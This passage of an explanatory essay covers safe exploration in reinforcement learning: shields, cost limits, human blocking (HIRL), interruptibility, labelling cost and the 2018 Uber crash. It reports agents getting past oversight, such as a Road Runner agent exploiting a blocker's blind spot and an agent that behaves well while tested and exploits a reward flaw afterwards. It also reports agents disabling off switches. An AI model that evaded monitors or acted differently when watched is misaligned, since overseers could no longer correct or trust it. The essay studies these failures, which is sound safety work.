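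Researchers are still extending shielding. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) covers adaptive shields, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier attempts to build shields for environments with unknown dynamics. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers probabilistic guarantees. Such a guarantee can leave the agent more freedom than an absolute one, but it allows some catastrophes unless the probability of safety is exactly 1.

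### Limits on expected cost

A designer can also limit how much harm the agent causes on average. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit. Suppose each catastrophe costs 1, the limit is 0.01 per episode, and there is no discounting. A policy that causes an average of one catastrophe per 100 episodes then meets the constraint.

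*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that changes the policy in small steps and estimates before each step whether the new policy will stay within a set limit on unsafe behavior. In tests, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. The method kept unsafe behavior close to the limit throughout training. Ordinary penalties were much harder to set. For a four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to a great deal of unsafe behavior, while with a coefficient of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

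Setting the limit to zero would not make this a complete safeguard. The method estimates costs from what the agent has already done, so an agent that starts without knowledge has to enter an unsafe state before the constraint can influence it. Each update can also exceed the limit by as much as

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far one update may change the policy. To find ε, one asks how much the expected cost would change if the agent used the new policy for a single action, and takes the largest such change over all states. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives an excess of about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never be more than 100, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing.

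The experiments went much better than this worst case, but Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors can produce a policy that breaks the limit. They add a recovery step that brings the cost back down, which is enough when the limit applies to an average but comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return to the starting point. An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually undo any mistake. Most exploration methods assume ergodicity, but a helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel let the designer choose a safety level, such as 0.98. A policy meets that level if an agent recalled at a random time could get back to its starting point with probability at least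 0.98, given its beliefs about the environment.

The agent needs these beliefs before it can judge whether a move is safe. In one of their grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can descend any cliff but climb only one level at a time. One move is safe with probability 0.8, because an unseen square would block the way back at only one of its five possible heights. This calculation depends on knowing in advance that all five heights are equally likely.

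Another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples closely resembles the two doors. The agent knows for certain that a way back exists, but the first move back differs between two equally likely worlds. They count entering such a state as unsafe because the agent would not know which way to take.

They also simulated a rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, starting with satellite measurements of the terrain. At a safety level of 0.98, the rover gained more than twice as much information as an ordinary explorer, which soon got stuck in a crater. At a level of 1, safe exploration was impossible, so the rover could explore only if its operators accepted some risk of losing it.

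*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) takes a related approach, in which a rover starts from a set of points known to be safe and cautiously expands outward. Ergodicity remains a research topic, as in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026). But an agent that can return to where it started may still have caused harm. For example, a car can usually drive home after hitting a pedestrian. To rule this out, the designer would have to include the pedestrian's health in the state and require that the agent be able to restore it, so the designer would again have to know beforehand what matters.

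### What a person adds

The two doors make these methods easier to compare, because each method needs some piece of information to identify the safe door.

| Method | What would identify the safe door | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A simulated pit behind the correct door | The agent may learn to prefer the wrong door |
| Demonstrations | A record of someone using the safe door | The agent has nothing to copy |
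| Hand-written rules | A rule that names the dangerous door | Nothing blocks that door |
| Shield | An abstraction that places the pit correctly | The shield blocks both doors, or permits the wrong one if the abstraction is mistaken |
| Cost limit | A safe starting policy, or costs from earlier falls | The agent may fall before the limit has any effect |
| Keeping a way back | Beliefs that favour one door | Any safety level above 0.5 rules out both doors |
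| Human overseer | A person who knows where the pit is | The person has to guess or block both doors |

Human intervention is not an absolutely complete safeguard, because a person who doesn't know where the pit is cannot protect the agent from it. But with the other methods, designers must supply most of the relevant information before the agent starts exploring, while an overseer, as Abel and colleagues point out, can wait to see which states the agent reaches. For example, nobody has to foresee a mattress on the motorway if the person in the car recognises it when it comes into view. This is an advantage in environments too varied to describe in advance, provided that events unfold slowly enough for a person to react.

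Saunders and colleagues' claim is therefore strongest for complex tasks such as driving, where test drivers already intervene. It is weak for tasks that engineers can describe completely, because a shield can then provide a proof of safety that a person cannot. The broader claim of Xu and colleagues holds in both settings, though partly because "external knowledge" is such a broad term.

### How accurate does the overseer have to be?

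Most people know roughly how good or bad an action is, but the two-door argument covers only overseers who are either informed or ignorant. Let V(a) be the true long-run value of taking action a in the current state and acting optimally afterwards, and suppose the overseer's estimate, H(a), is off by at most β. The rule of Abel and colleagues blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate, M. This gives the two guarantees mentioned earlier, and both have short proofs.

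This rule never blocks the best action, a\*. No action has a true value above V(a\*), so no estimate can exceed V(a\*) + β, and neither can M. The estimate for a\* is at least V(a\*) − β, so it is at most 2β below M and the overseer allows the action.

The rule also limits how bad an allowed action can be. If the overseer allows a, then:

- H(a) ≥ M − 2β, because otherwise the rule would have blocked it.
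- M ≥ H(a\*) ≥ V(a\*) − β, because M is the highest estimate and the estimate for a\* is off by at most β.
- V(a) ≥ H(a) − β, because the estimate for a is also off by at most β.

Together, these give V(a) ≥ V(a\*) − 4β. With β = 5, the overseer blocks any action whose estimate is more than 10 below the highest, and no allowed action is more than 20 worse than the best. The following case reaches that limit. The highest estimate is 95, so the cut-off is 85.

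| Action | True value | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 | 95 | Allowed |
| Second | 80 | 85 | Allowed |
| Third | 79 | 84 | Blocked |

Abel and colleagues state the same limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof does not cover that case, and the limit is false there. Consider an environment with one state and two actions, which give rewards of 20 and 0 and always lead back to the same state. With γ = 0.99, always taking the first action is worth 2,000. Taking the second action once and then returning to the first is worth 1,980. An overseer who estimates these values at 1,995 and 1,985 is within β = 5 of the truth and allows both actions. An agent that takes the second action every time earns nothing, so it loses 2,000, which is far above the limit of 20.

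The correct bound for the whole policy is 4β / (1 − γ), which is 2,000 in this example. It follows from an equation that Achiam and colleagues use, in which the difference in value between two policies equals the average advantage of one policy's actions over the other policy, divided by 1 − γ.

The bound on single actions is more useful for preventing catastrophes. The overseer always blocks an action that is certain to lose 1,000 more than the best one, because that is far beyond the limit of 20. But the values are averages over possible outcomes, so an action with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is only 10 worse than a safe one, and the overseer may allow it even if every estimate is right. An agent that takes 300 such actions has about a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. A larger penalty for the catastrophe lowers the probability that the overseer tolerates, but no finite penalty lowers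 it to zero.

The guarantee also requires the estimates to be accurate for every action in every state, including actions whose dangers the overseer has never thought of. At the two doors, the true values are 1 and −200. An overseer who doesn't know which is which might estimate both at −99.5, halfway between. Each estimate is off by 100.5, so the rule blocks only actions more than 201 below the highest estimate. Both doors have the same estimate, so the overseer allows the agent to open either one.

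## How well can a classifier take over the human's blocking?

Deep reinforcement learning on a video game takes millions of steps, too many for a person to watch, and the agent may propose a catastrophic action at any of them. In HIRL, Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person block catastrophic actions for a few hours, then trained a model, the *blocker*, on the person's decisions and had it take over. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in two Atari games. In a third, the agent found a catastrophe that the blocker did not recognise and repeated it for the points.

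### From a list to a classifier

In a small environment, a list of blocked actions can replace the person. Abel and colleagues proposed software that stores every state-action pair the person blocks. In the lava grid, it would store "cell 33, right" after one attempt and block that move from then on. Once the list contains every catastrophic pair, the person can stop watching.

A list does not work when states are images, because the same screen rarely appears twice. For these cases, Abel and colleagues proposed a classifier that learns from the person's decisions and generalises to screens that were not in its training data. If it performs well on labelled examples held back from training, it replaces the person. Otherwise, the person keeps blocking until there are enough examples. Because this could take a very long time, Abel and colleagues suggested enlarging the training set with artificial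 states, for example by adding noise to real ones and keeping their labels.

They also anticipated the main difficulty, distribution shift. The classifier has to catch every catastrophic action, even though the agent gets into new kinds of situations as it learns.

### The three phases of HIRL

In HIRL, a new agent first plays a game at reduced speed while a person watches every frame and blocks catastrophic actions. This phase lasts about four and a half hours, and two of the researchers took the person's role. The software stores each screen with the agent's proposed action and a label for whether the person blocked it. In Space Invaders, four hours produced about 40,000 labelled frames.

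The researchers then pause the game and train the blocker, a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters to detect patterns. It takes in the screen and the proposed action and outputs a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the person would be more likely to block the action. The blocker receives a colour image of 105 by 80 pixels, while the Pong and Road Runner agents receive a greyscale image of 42 by 42, so the blocker can detect details that those agents cannot. The network is small. For Pong, it has two layers of four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units.

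In the last phase, the blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The agent continues to learn, but the blocker does not.

The blocker intervenes when an action's score exceeds a threshold that the researchers choose. Suppose 117 of 120 catastrophic actions score above 0.5, and the other three score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.06. A threshold of 0.5 would miss those three. A threshold of 0.05 would miss none, but it would also block every safe action that scores above 0.05.

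Saunders and colleagues chose a low threshold to avoid misses. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task.

A blocker whose threshold catches every known catastrophe may still miss later ones. The Pong training data contained about 120 catastrophic actions. A blocker that misses 2.5% of catastrophes would catch all of 120 random examples about one time in twenty. The labelled data alone therefore cannot establish near-perfect reliability, even if the agent's behaviour never changes.

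A low threshold causes more false alarms, which can do lasting damage to learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses experience to estimate how an environment works and builds a shield from the estimate. Under a strict version of the shield, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made little difference in some environments, but in two others it kept the agent from finding better routes. Learned shields also didn't always prevent unsafe episodes. With one of the estimation methods, the final policy's chance of an unsafe episode was 8.2% in one environment, 2.8% in another, and 0.0% in two more.

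### Replacing a blocked action

Ideally, the blocker would also learn which safe action the person would substitute. Saunders and colleagues simplified this part because they thought doing so was unlikely to affect their conclusions. They used the fixed substitutes described earlier, moving up in Pong and withholding the shot in Space Invaders.

In the game Road Runner, a coyote chases a cartoon bird along a road. A fixed substitute action would hardly work there, because the safe direction depends on where the coyote is. The researchers instead used *action pruning*. When the blocker rejects an action, no action is sent to the game. The agent receives a penalty and has to choose again until the blocker accepts its choice.

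Blocking this way could leave the agent with no options, so the blocker always allows the action it considers least likely to be catastrophic. If every available action leads to a death, the blocker still allows one of them. This is rarely a problem with locally avoidable catastrophes, which by definition can be avoided until the last moment. With non-local catastrophes, the blocker would always allow a catastrophic action once the agent could no longer avoid one.

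### Results in three games

No outcome in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues designated one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. They trained the Pong and Road Runner agents with A3C, a method that adjusts the policy directly, and the Space Invaders agents with Double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

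| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The bird loses a life on Level 1 | 100 deaths per million frames, against 5,000 without oversight |

The Road Runner rates correspond to 0.0001 and 0.005 deaths per frame. A fifty-fold reduction is large, but at the lower rate an agent still dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. The peer-reviewed version that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018 covers only Pong and Space Invaders.

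The agents also learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, even though it in effect changes the rules. In Pong, for example, "down" near the bottom of the screen now moves the paddle up. Agents with a blocker improved faster than agents that received penalties without blocking.

In Space Invaders, the researchers also had to intervene in the data collection. The agent starts at the left of the screen, below the first of several barriers. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting that barrier, the agent stayed to the barrier's left, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier, so the training data contained no examples of it shooting them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for such examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes at the centre or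 right of the screen and returned to the normal start once the overseer had finished.

This solution required the researchers to know which examples were missing. In a video game, they could see the barriers that the agent had not visited. It would be much harder to tell which road accidents were missing from a car's training data.

All three games also have their catastrophes near the beginning, so the overseer saw them within hours. If a catastrophe first occurred on a later level, the person would have to watch until the agent got there. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says that for this reason it might be impossible in many domains to hand over fully to the blocker. Someone would have to keep watching, or the system would have to detect new situations and call the person back.

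### Using the same blocker on other agents

A blocker takes a screen and an action as input, so it can protect agents other than the one that supplied its training data. Researchers comparing several learning methods on one task would then need a person only once. But a different agent may visit different states, which is another source of distribution shift.

Saunders and colleagues tested their Pong blocker on A3C agents with different network designs and settings, and on a Double DQN agent. They also tested it on a "catastrophe loving" agent, which they had trained on a version of Pong that rewarded moving into the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe in all the tests, and every agent still mastered the game.

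The test with the catastrophe-loving agent is the most demanding, because the agent heads straight for the zone and gives the blocker many more chances to fail. It is still limited evidence about harder tasks. In Pong, an action is catastrophic if it takes the paddle into the zone, and the paddle can do little except move up and down, so few ways of entering the zone look unlike the training examples.

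### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues tested whether blocking was necessary by comparing HIRL with a penalty-only method. In both, a person blocked all catastrophes at the start of training. After that, the penalty-only agents could take catastrophic actions but received a large negative reward for each one.

The penalties in Pong and Road Runner were large enough that an agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best score agents achieved without oversight in Pong, and 15,000 points larger in Road Runner. Space Invaders was a weaker test because the learning method there counted every reward as either +1 or −1, so a single success elsewhere in the game could make up for shooting a barrier.

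The penalty-only agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. In Pong, the agent kept causing catastrophes even though it did not gain from them. Saunders and colleagues suspected two causes. A3C chooses actions at random, using probabilities its network assigns, so even a well-trained agent might occasionally pick a catastrophic action. Alternatively, the agent might be forgetting what it had learned.

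They separated the two explanations by measuring how often a HIRL agent that had mastered Pong attempted a catastrophic action. Each attempt would have caused a catastrophe if the blocker had not stopped it. They removed chance by making the policy deterministic, so that it always chose the most probable action, and removed forgetting by switching learning off.

| Learning | Policy | Attempts per episode | Roughly one attempt every |
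|---|---|---|---|
| On | Stochastic | 0.012 | 83 episodes |
| On | Deterministic | 0.079 | 13 episodes |
| Off | Stochastic | 0.003 | 333 episodes |
| Off | Deterministic | 0 | None observed |

Chance explains only the third row. With learning on, making the policy deterministic increased the number of attempts. Switching learning off reduced the number for both kinds of policy, which strongly suggests forgetting. The evidence is clearer for the deterministic policy, where the difference is more than four times its standard error, compared with about twice for the stochastic policy.

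After the agent had mastered the game, Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the network assigned to a catastrophic action. It kept moving between one in a billion, which is appropriate, and 0.3. This may explain why the deterministic policy did worse while learning continued. When the catastrophic action becomes the most probable, a deterministic policy chooses it every time, whereas a stochastic policy sometimes chooses another.

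The blocker has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning. After mastering Pong, the regular A3C agent still attempted about ten catastrophes per million frames. At that rate, another 100 million frames of training would include about 1,000 attempts. The agent's good record is little assurance of future safety, because its policy may be safe at one moment and dangerous a little later.

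*Q&A with William Saunders* describes the hope that the agent will eventually stop proposing blocked actions and be safe to deploy. The last row of the table supports this for a policy that no longer learns and makes no random choices. But someone would have to freeze the policy at a good moment, and it could not adapt afterwards. The result also comes from Pong, where a frozen agent keeps encountering much the same situations.

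The blocker avoids this kind of forgetting because it stops training before it takes over. The agent's weights change with every new experience, but the knowledge of what is catastrophic is stored in a separate network that stays the same. The drawback is that if the blocker fails to recognize some catastrophes when it takes over, it cannot learn to recognize them later.

### How the agent got past the Road Runner blocker

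In Road Runner, the bird scores points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote. On Level 1, it can easily avoid death by running away. But dying at the right moment sends it back to repeat part of the level, and an agent that has not yet mastered Level 2 scores more points by replaying Level 1. Deep reinforcement learning agents often learn to exploit this by dying repeatedly.

The blocker was supposed to keep the agent from dying for points by stopping every death on Level 1. An early version seemed to work. Deaths were rare except in brief spikes, and the agent's score fell during those spikes, so it was not dying for points. After 16 million frames, however, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume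 that the blocker failed because this position looks different from others in the game.

They then spent only 20 minutes going through the 20,000 frames of training data and correcting labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 2,000 to 100 per million frames. The improvement indicates that some of the blocker's errors came from mistakes by the human overseers. We can't tell from this how much of the failure was due to wrong labels and how much to the unfamiliar position.

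The researchers could make this correction only because they could tolerate the failure. An average of 2,000 deaths per million frames amounts to more than 30,000 deaths over 16 million frames. The low death rate had not revealed this weakness in the blocker before the agent found its trick.

### Why reward leads to the blocker's errors

*Adversarial examples* are images that cause a classifier to make a mistake, and people usually construct them on purpose. Saunders and colleagues point out that the Road Runner agent's random exploration amounted to a search for such examples, even though the agent had no information about the blocker and no plan to defeat it. Reward then made the agent return to the ones it found.

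Suppose there are 1,000 different ways to die in a game, each of which would earn the agent 100 extra points. The blocker recognises 999 of them and imposes a penalty of 200 for each attempt. The agent uses Q-learning, with all estimates starting at 0 and moving a tenth of the way towards each result. After it has tried every way once, its estimates are:

- −20 for each of the 999 ways that the blocker recognises.
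- +10 for the one way that it misses.

If safe play is worth 0, then whenever the agent follows its estimates, it now chooses the way of dying that the blocker misses. The blocker therefore misses nearly all the deaths that the agent now attempts, even though a test on randomly chosen deaths would have found that it misses only one in 1,000.

The example depends on a miss both letting the catastrophic action through and sparing the agent the penalty. A larger penalty would therefore not help. A penalty of 200 million would make the other 999 estimates much lower, but the estimate for the missed way would still be +10. Since a game counts lives, one could penalise the death itself. That would remove the gain, but only after the agent had died, and a real catastrophe cannot serve as a training example.

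The agent also has to gain something from the catastrophe to have a reason to exploit the blocker's mistakes. In Pong, moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen earns no points, so an agent that slipped past the blocker would have had no reason to do so again. The difference in results between Pong and Road Runner may therefore be partly due to incentives, and not only to how complicated the catastrophes are. The two games differ in both respects, so we cannot tell from these experiments how much each contributed.

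A blocker's accuracy is hard to estimate in advance because held-out examples come from the agent's early behaviour, before it has had time to search for the blocker's errors. A more capable agent can search more effectively, and longer training gives it more chances to find them. To be safe against such an agent, the blocker has to correctly classify the actions the agent will eventually find most rewarding, which may be very rare in the training data.

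### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent might be less inclined to get past a blocker if it did not learn from the blocker's interventions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied when this is possible. They describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

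An agent is *safely interruptible*, roughly, if it eventually learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a robot would keep going outside and would have no reason to hide from the person or disable its off switch.

An example from their proof shows how interruptions can change an agent's choice. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying in one place, or 1 at every step by also visiting a second place. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and visiting is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If an overseer interrupts at least half of the visits and the agent earns nothing on those steps, visiting is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account stays where nobody interrupts it.

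Whether the agent takes them into account depends on its learning rule. After an action that brings reward r and leads to state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

*Sarsa*, a closely related method, moves its estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

where a_next is the action that actually comes next. If the overseer overrides the agent in s′, a_next is the overseer's action. Sarsa therefore makes places with frequent interruptions look worse, while Q-learning still values them by the best action the agent could take there.

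Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by replacing a_next in its update formula with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the overseer has carried out a different action.

### Learning to fool the overseer

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to overseers who react to an agent's whole policy, and cite the Road Runner failure as the kind of problem they hope to avoid. They argue that an agent might escape interference either by steering towards states with less oversight or by changing its policy so that the overseer does not object.

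Their main experiment lets the agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 point in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In 10% of cases, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose, so that it experiences both.

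| Learning method | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the stated rewards and the 10% rule. Each method learned the same policy in all of 100 training runs.

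Q-learning never adapted to the supervisor, who caught it every time. Ordinary Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation. *Evolution strategies*, which try variations of a policy and keep those that earn more in total, learned to behave well while the supervisor was testing the policy and to exploit the flaw in the reward function afterwards. This earned the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour is preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

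Ignoring interventions is not always desirable. In another of their tests, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions then become random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it ignored this change to its actions too. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky, but in a separate test they disabled their off switch, which Q-learning did not do.

### Which of these results apply to HIRL?

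A HIRL agent records the action it proposed, together with a penalty, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's agents learn from the action that was carried out. Langlois and Everitt note that if the agent observes the action it chose rather than the modified one, even Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the environment and learns to account for it. The Double DQN agent in Space Invaders did this by staying away from the barriers where the overseer had blocked it.

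HIRL's designers intended the agent to learn from the penalty. This matters because an agent that keeps proposing catastrophic actions gives the blocker more chances to make a mistake. The Pong agent proposed one about every 166 frames at first and one about every 100,000 frames after it had learned to avoid them. If a blocker missed one proposal in 1,000 at random, there would be about six catastrophes per million frames at first and one per 100 million later. In Road Runner, however, the agent learned to repeat the actions that got through, so the blocker's misses were not random.

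The designer therefore has to choose between penalizing blocked actions and hiding the interventions from the learning rule, and both carry risks. A penalty reduces the number of catastrophic proposals, but it makes catastrophic actions that the blocker misses more attractive than those it catches. Hiding the interventions removes that penalty, but the agent may keep proposing catastrophic actions forever, and any reward for a catastrophe that gets through remains. Q-learning would still have learned to die in the corner of the Road Runner screen, because that action wasn't blocked and led to more points.

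The proofs about interruptions also conflict with the aim of zero catastrophes. To guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy, both papers require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. An overseer who always blocks catastrophic actions makes this impossible. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the overseer's interruptions fail with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time. Under one schedule that satisfies their proof, an interruption still fails 1% of the time after 10,000 visits to a state. That failure rate is too high for keeping a car from hitting a pedestrian, though it is acceptable for carrying a robot in from the rain.

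Neither paper offers a prediction for A3C, the method used in Pong and Road Runner. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early method from the same family as A3C, alongside Q-learning and evolution strategies in a small environment with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to carry out the actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning always chose the best action and earned −0.46 on average, while evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the best two actions and earned −0.54. It did not ignore the modification or exploit it, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

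The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the agent's *critic*, which estimates long-run reward, on the action that was carried out as well as the unsafe proposal. In Pong, the agent would then learn from one blocked move that proposing "down" brings a penalty and also what resulted from moving "up". HIRL's agents received only the penalty, so they learned nothing about the value of the substitute action.

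It also matters whether the agent trains with the safeguard in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) tested this with simulated robots in competitive games, using a safety filter that modifies dangerous actions. Adding the filter to policies that had trained without it raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points. But these policies had not learned to work with the filter, and they gained no competitive skill from it. A policy that had trained with the filter from the start was safe in 90.0% of games and was hard for opponents to exploit. HIRL agents train under a blocker too, so they can learn to play well within its limits. Langlois and Everitt warn that an agent may instead learn to rely on an overseer who will not be there after training.

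## How much human time does blocking take, and how dependable is the person?

The Pong blocker needed only about four and a half hours of a person's time, because the catastrophe was simple and the agent attempted it often. For rarer catastrophes, the same procedure would take months or years. The procedure also relies on a person staying alert while almost nothing happens, which the investigation of a fatal crash in 2018 found to be a weak point.

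### The cost formula

Saunders and colleagues define the human cost of blocking, C, as the time a person needs to label enough observations to train the blocker. An observation is a state together with the action the agent proposes in it. If each label takes t seconds and the training set contains N observations, then

C = t × N

Most observations are safe, so N depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. Let ρ be the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and let K be the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. Then N = ρ × K, and

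C = t × ρ × K

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and K was 120, so the overseer labelled 166 × 120 = 19,920 observations, which took about 4.4 hours.

Saunders and colleagues assume that t cannot fall below 0.1 seconds, because people are slow. K was small in Pong because the catastrophe depends on little more than the paddle's height. More varied catastrophes would require more examples. ρ, which depends on the agent's behaviour, varies the most.

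After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, perhaps one already trained on a similar game, collecting 120 catastrophic examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of labelling around the clock, or 333 days at eight hours a day.

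Training a blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer. The person still has to see 120 catastrophic proposals, but has to look at 600 times as many safe ones to find them. The developers may want a blocker anyway, because they cannot be certain that the agent's caution will carry over from its old environment to the new one. Agents that learn faster can also increase the human time needed, because they stop proposing catastrophic actions sooner.

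One remedy that Saunders and colleagues propose is to have the agent seek out catastrophes early, through aggressive exploration or training in a simulator. If half the proposed actions were catastrophic, collecting 120 catastrophic examples would take just over three minutes. The blocker would also need many safe examples, so the real saving would be smaller. The early catastrophes may also be the wrong examples, because the blocker will mostly oversee a more experienced agent, which may get into different kinds of trouble.

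An agent also can't reach some catastrophes early in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character explores a series of rooms, one could define walking off a ledge and dying as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.1 seconds per frame, a person would need 10 million seconds to watch them all, which is 116 days around the clock or 347 eight-hour days. At the 0.8 seconds per label of the Pong experiment, it would take more than seven years of eight-hour days without a day off. In this case, a faster learner would reduce the time a person has to watch, because it would reach the last room sooner.

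### The cost of proof

The 120 catastrophic examples in Pong went into training the blocker. To find out how reliable a blocker is, its developers need further examples that it has not seen. Suppose it misses a fraction p of all catastrophic actions. The chance that it catches all of n independent test examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

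(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The table combines this bound with the formula for human time, assuming 0.8 seconds per label and someone labelling around the clock.

| Test catastrophes, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Labelling time if ρ = 166 | Labelling time if ρ = 100,000 |
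|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.6 days | 7.6 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 46 days | 76 years |

The difference between the first and last rows matters in practice. The trained Pong agent would attempt roughly 1,000 catastrophes in 100 million frames. A blocker with a 2.5% miss rate would let through about 25 of them, while one with a 0.01% miss rate would have about a 10% chance of letting any through.

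The bound assumes that the test examples are independent, but successive frames of a game are not. If the test set includes four nearly identical frames from each time the paddle approaches the forbidden zone, then 120 examples carry about as much information as 30, and the bound rises to 10%.

The bound applies only to catastrophes distributed like those in the test, so distribution shift weakens it further. If the agent's behaviour changes so that some situations make up as much as r times their previous share of its catastrophic attempts, the miss rate can also rise by a factor of up to r. With r = 100, a bound of 0.01% becomes 1%, and with r = 10,000 it guarantees nothing. Nobody knows r in advance. In Road Runner, the agent earned points from the blocker's misses, so its learning increased the share of situations that the blocker got wrong.

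Collecting the test examples is dangerous outside a simulator, because in each one the agent attempts a real catastrophic action that a person has to stop. An overseer who misses one catastrophic action in 1,000 would let through about 30 catastrophes while collecting 30,000 examples. The 3/n bound also applies to people, so someone would have to check 30,000 of the overseer's decisions on catastrophic actions and find no mistakes to show that the overseer misses fewer than one in 10,000.

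### The crash in Tempe

An overseer may miss a catastrophic action because they have too many decisions to give each one full attention, have too little time to decide, or cannot recognise the danger. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 helps to separate these causes. Uber was testing an automated driving system in a Volvo SUV, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m., the car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

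The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

- 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's sensors detected the woman about 107 metres ahead. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not work out that she was crossing the road.
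- 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system recognised that a collision was imminent. It then held back from braking for one second, without alerting the operator.
- 0.2 seconds before the impact, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.
- 0.02 seconds before the impact, the operator began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Uber thus accepted a higher risk that its software would miss hazards and relied on the operator to catch them.

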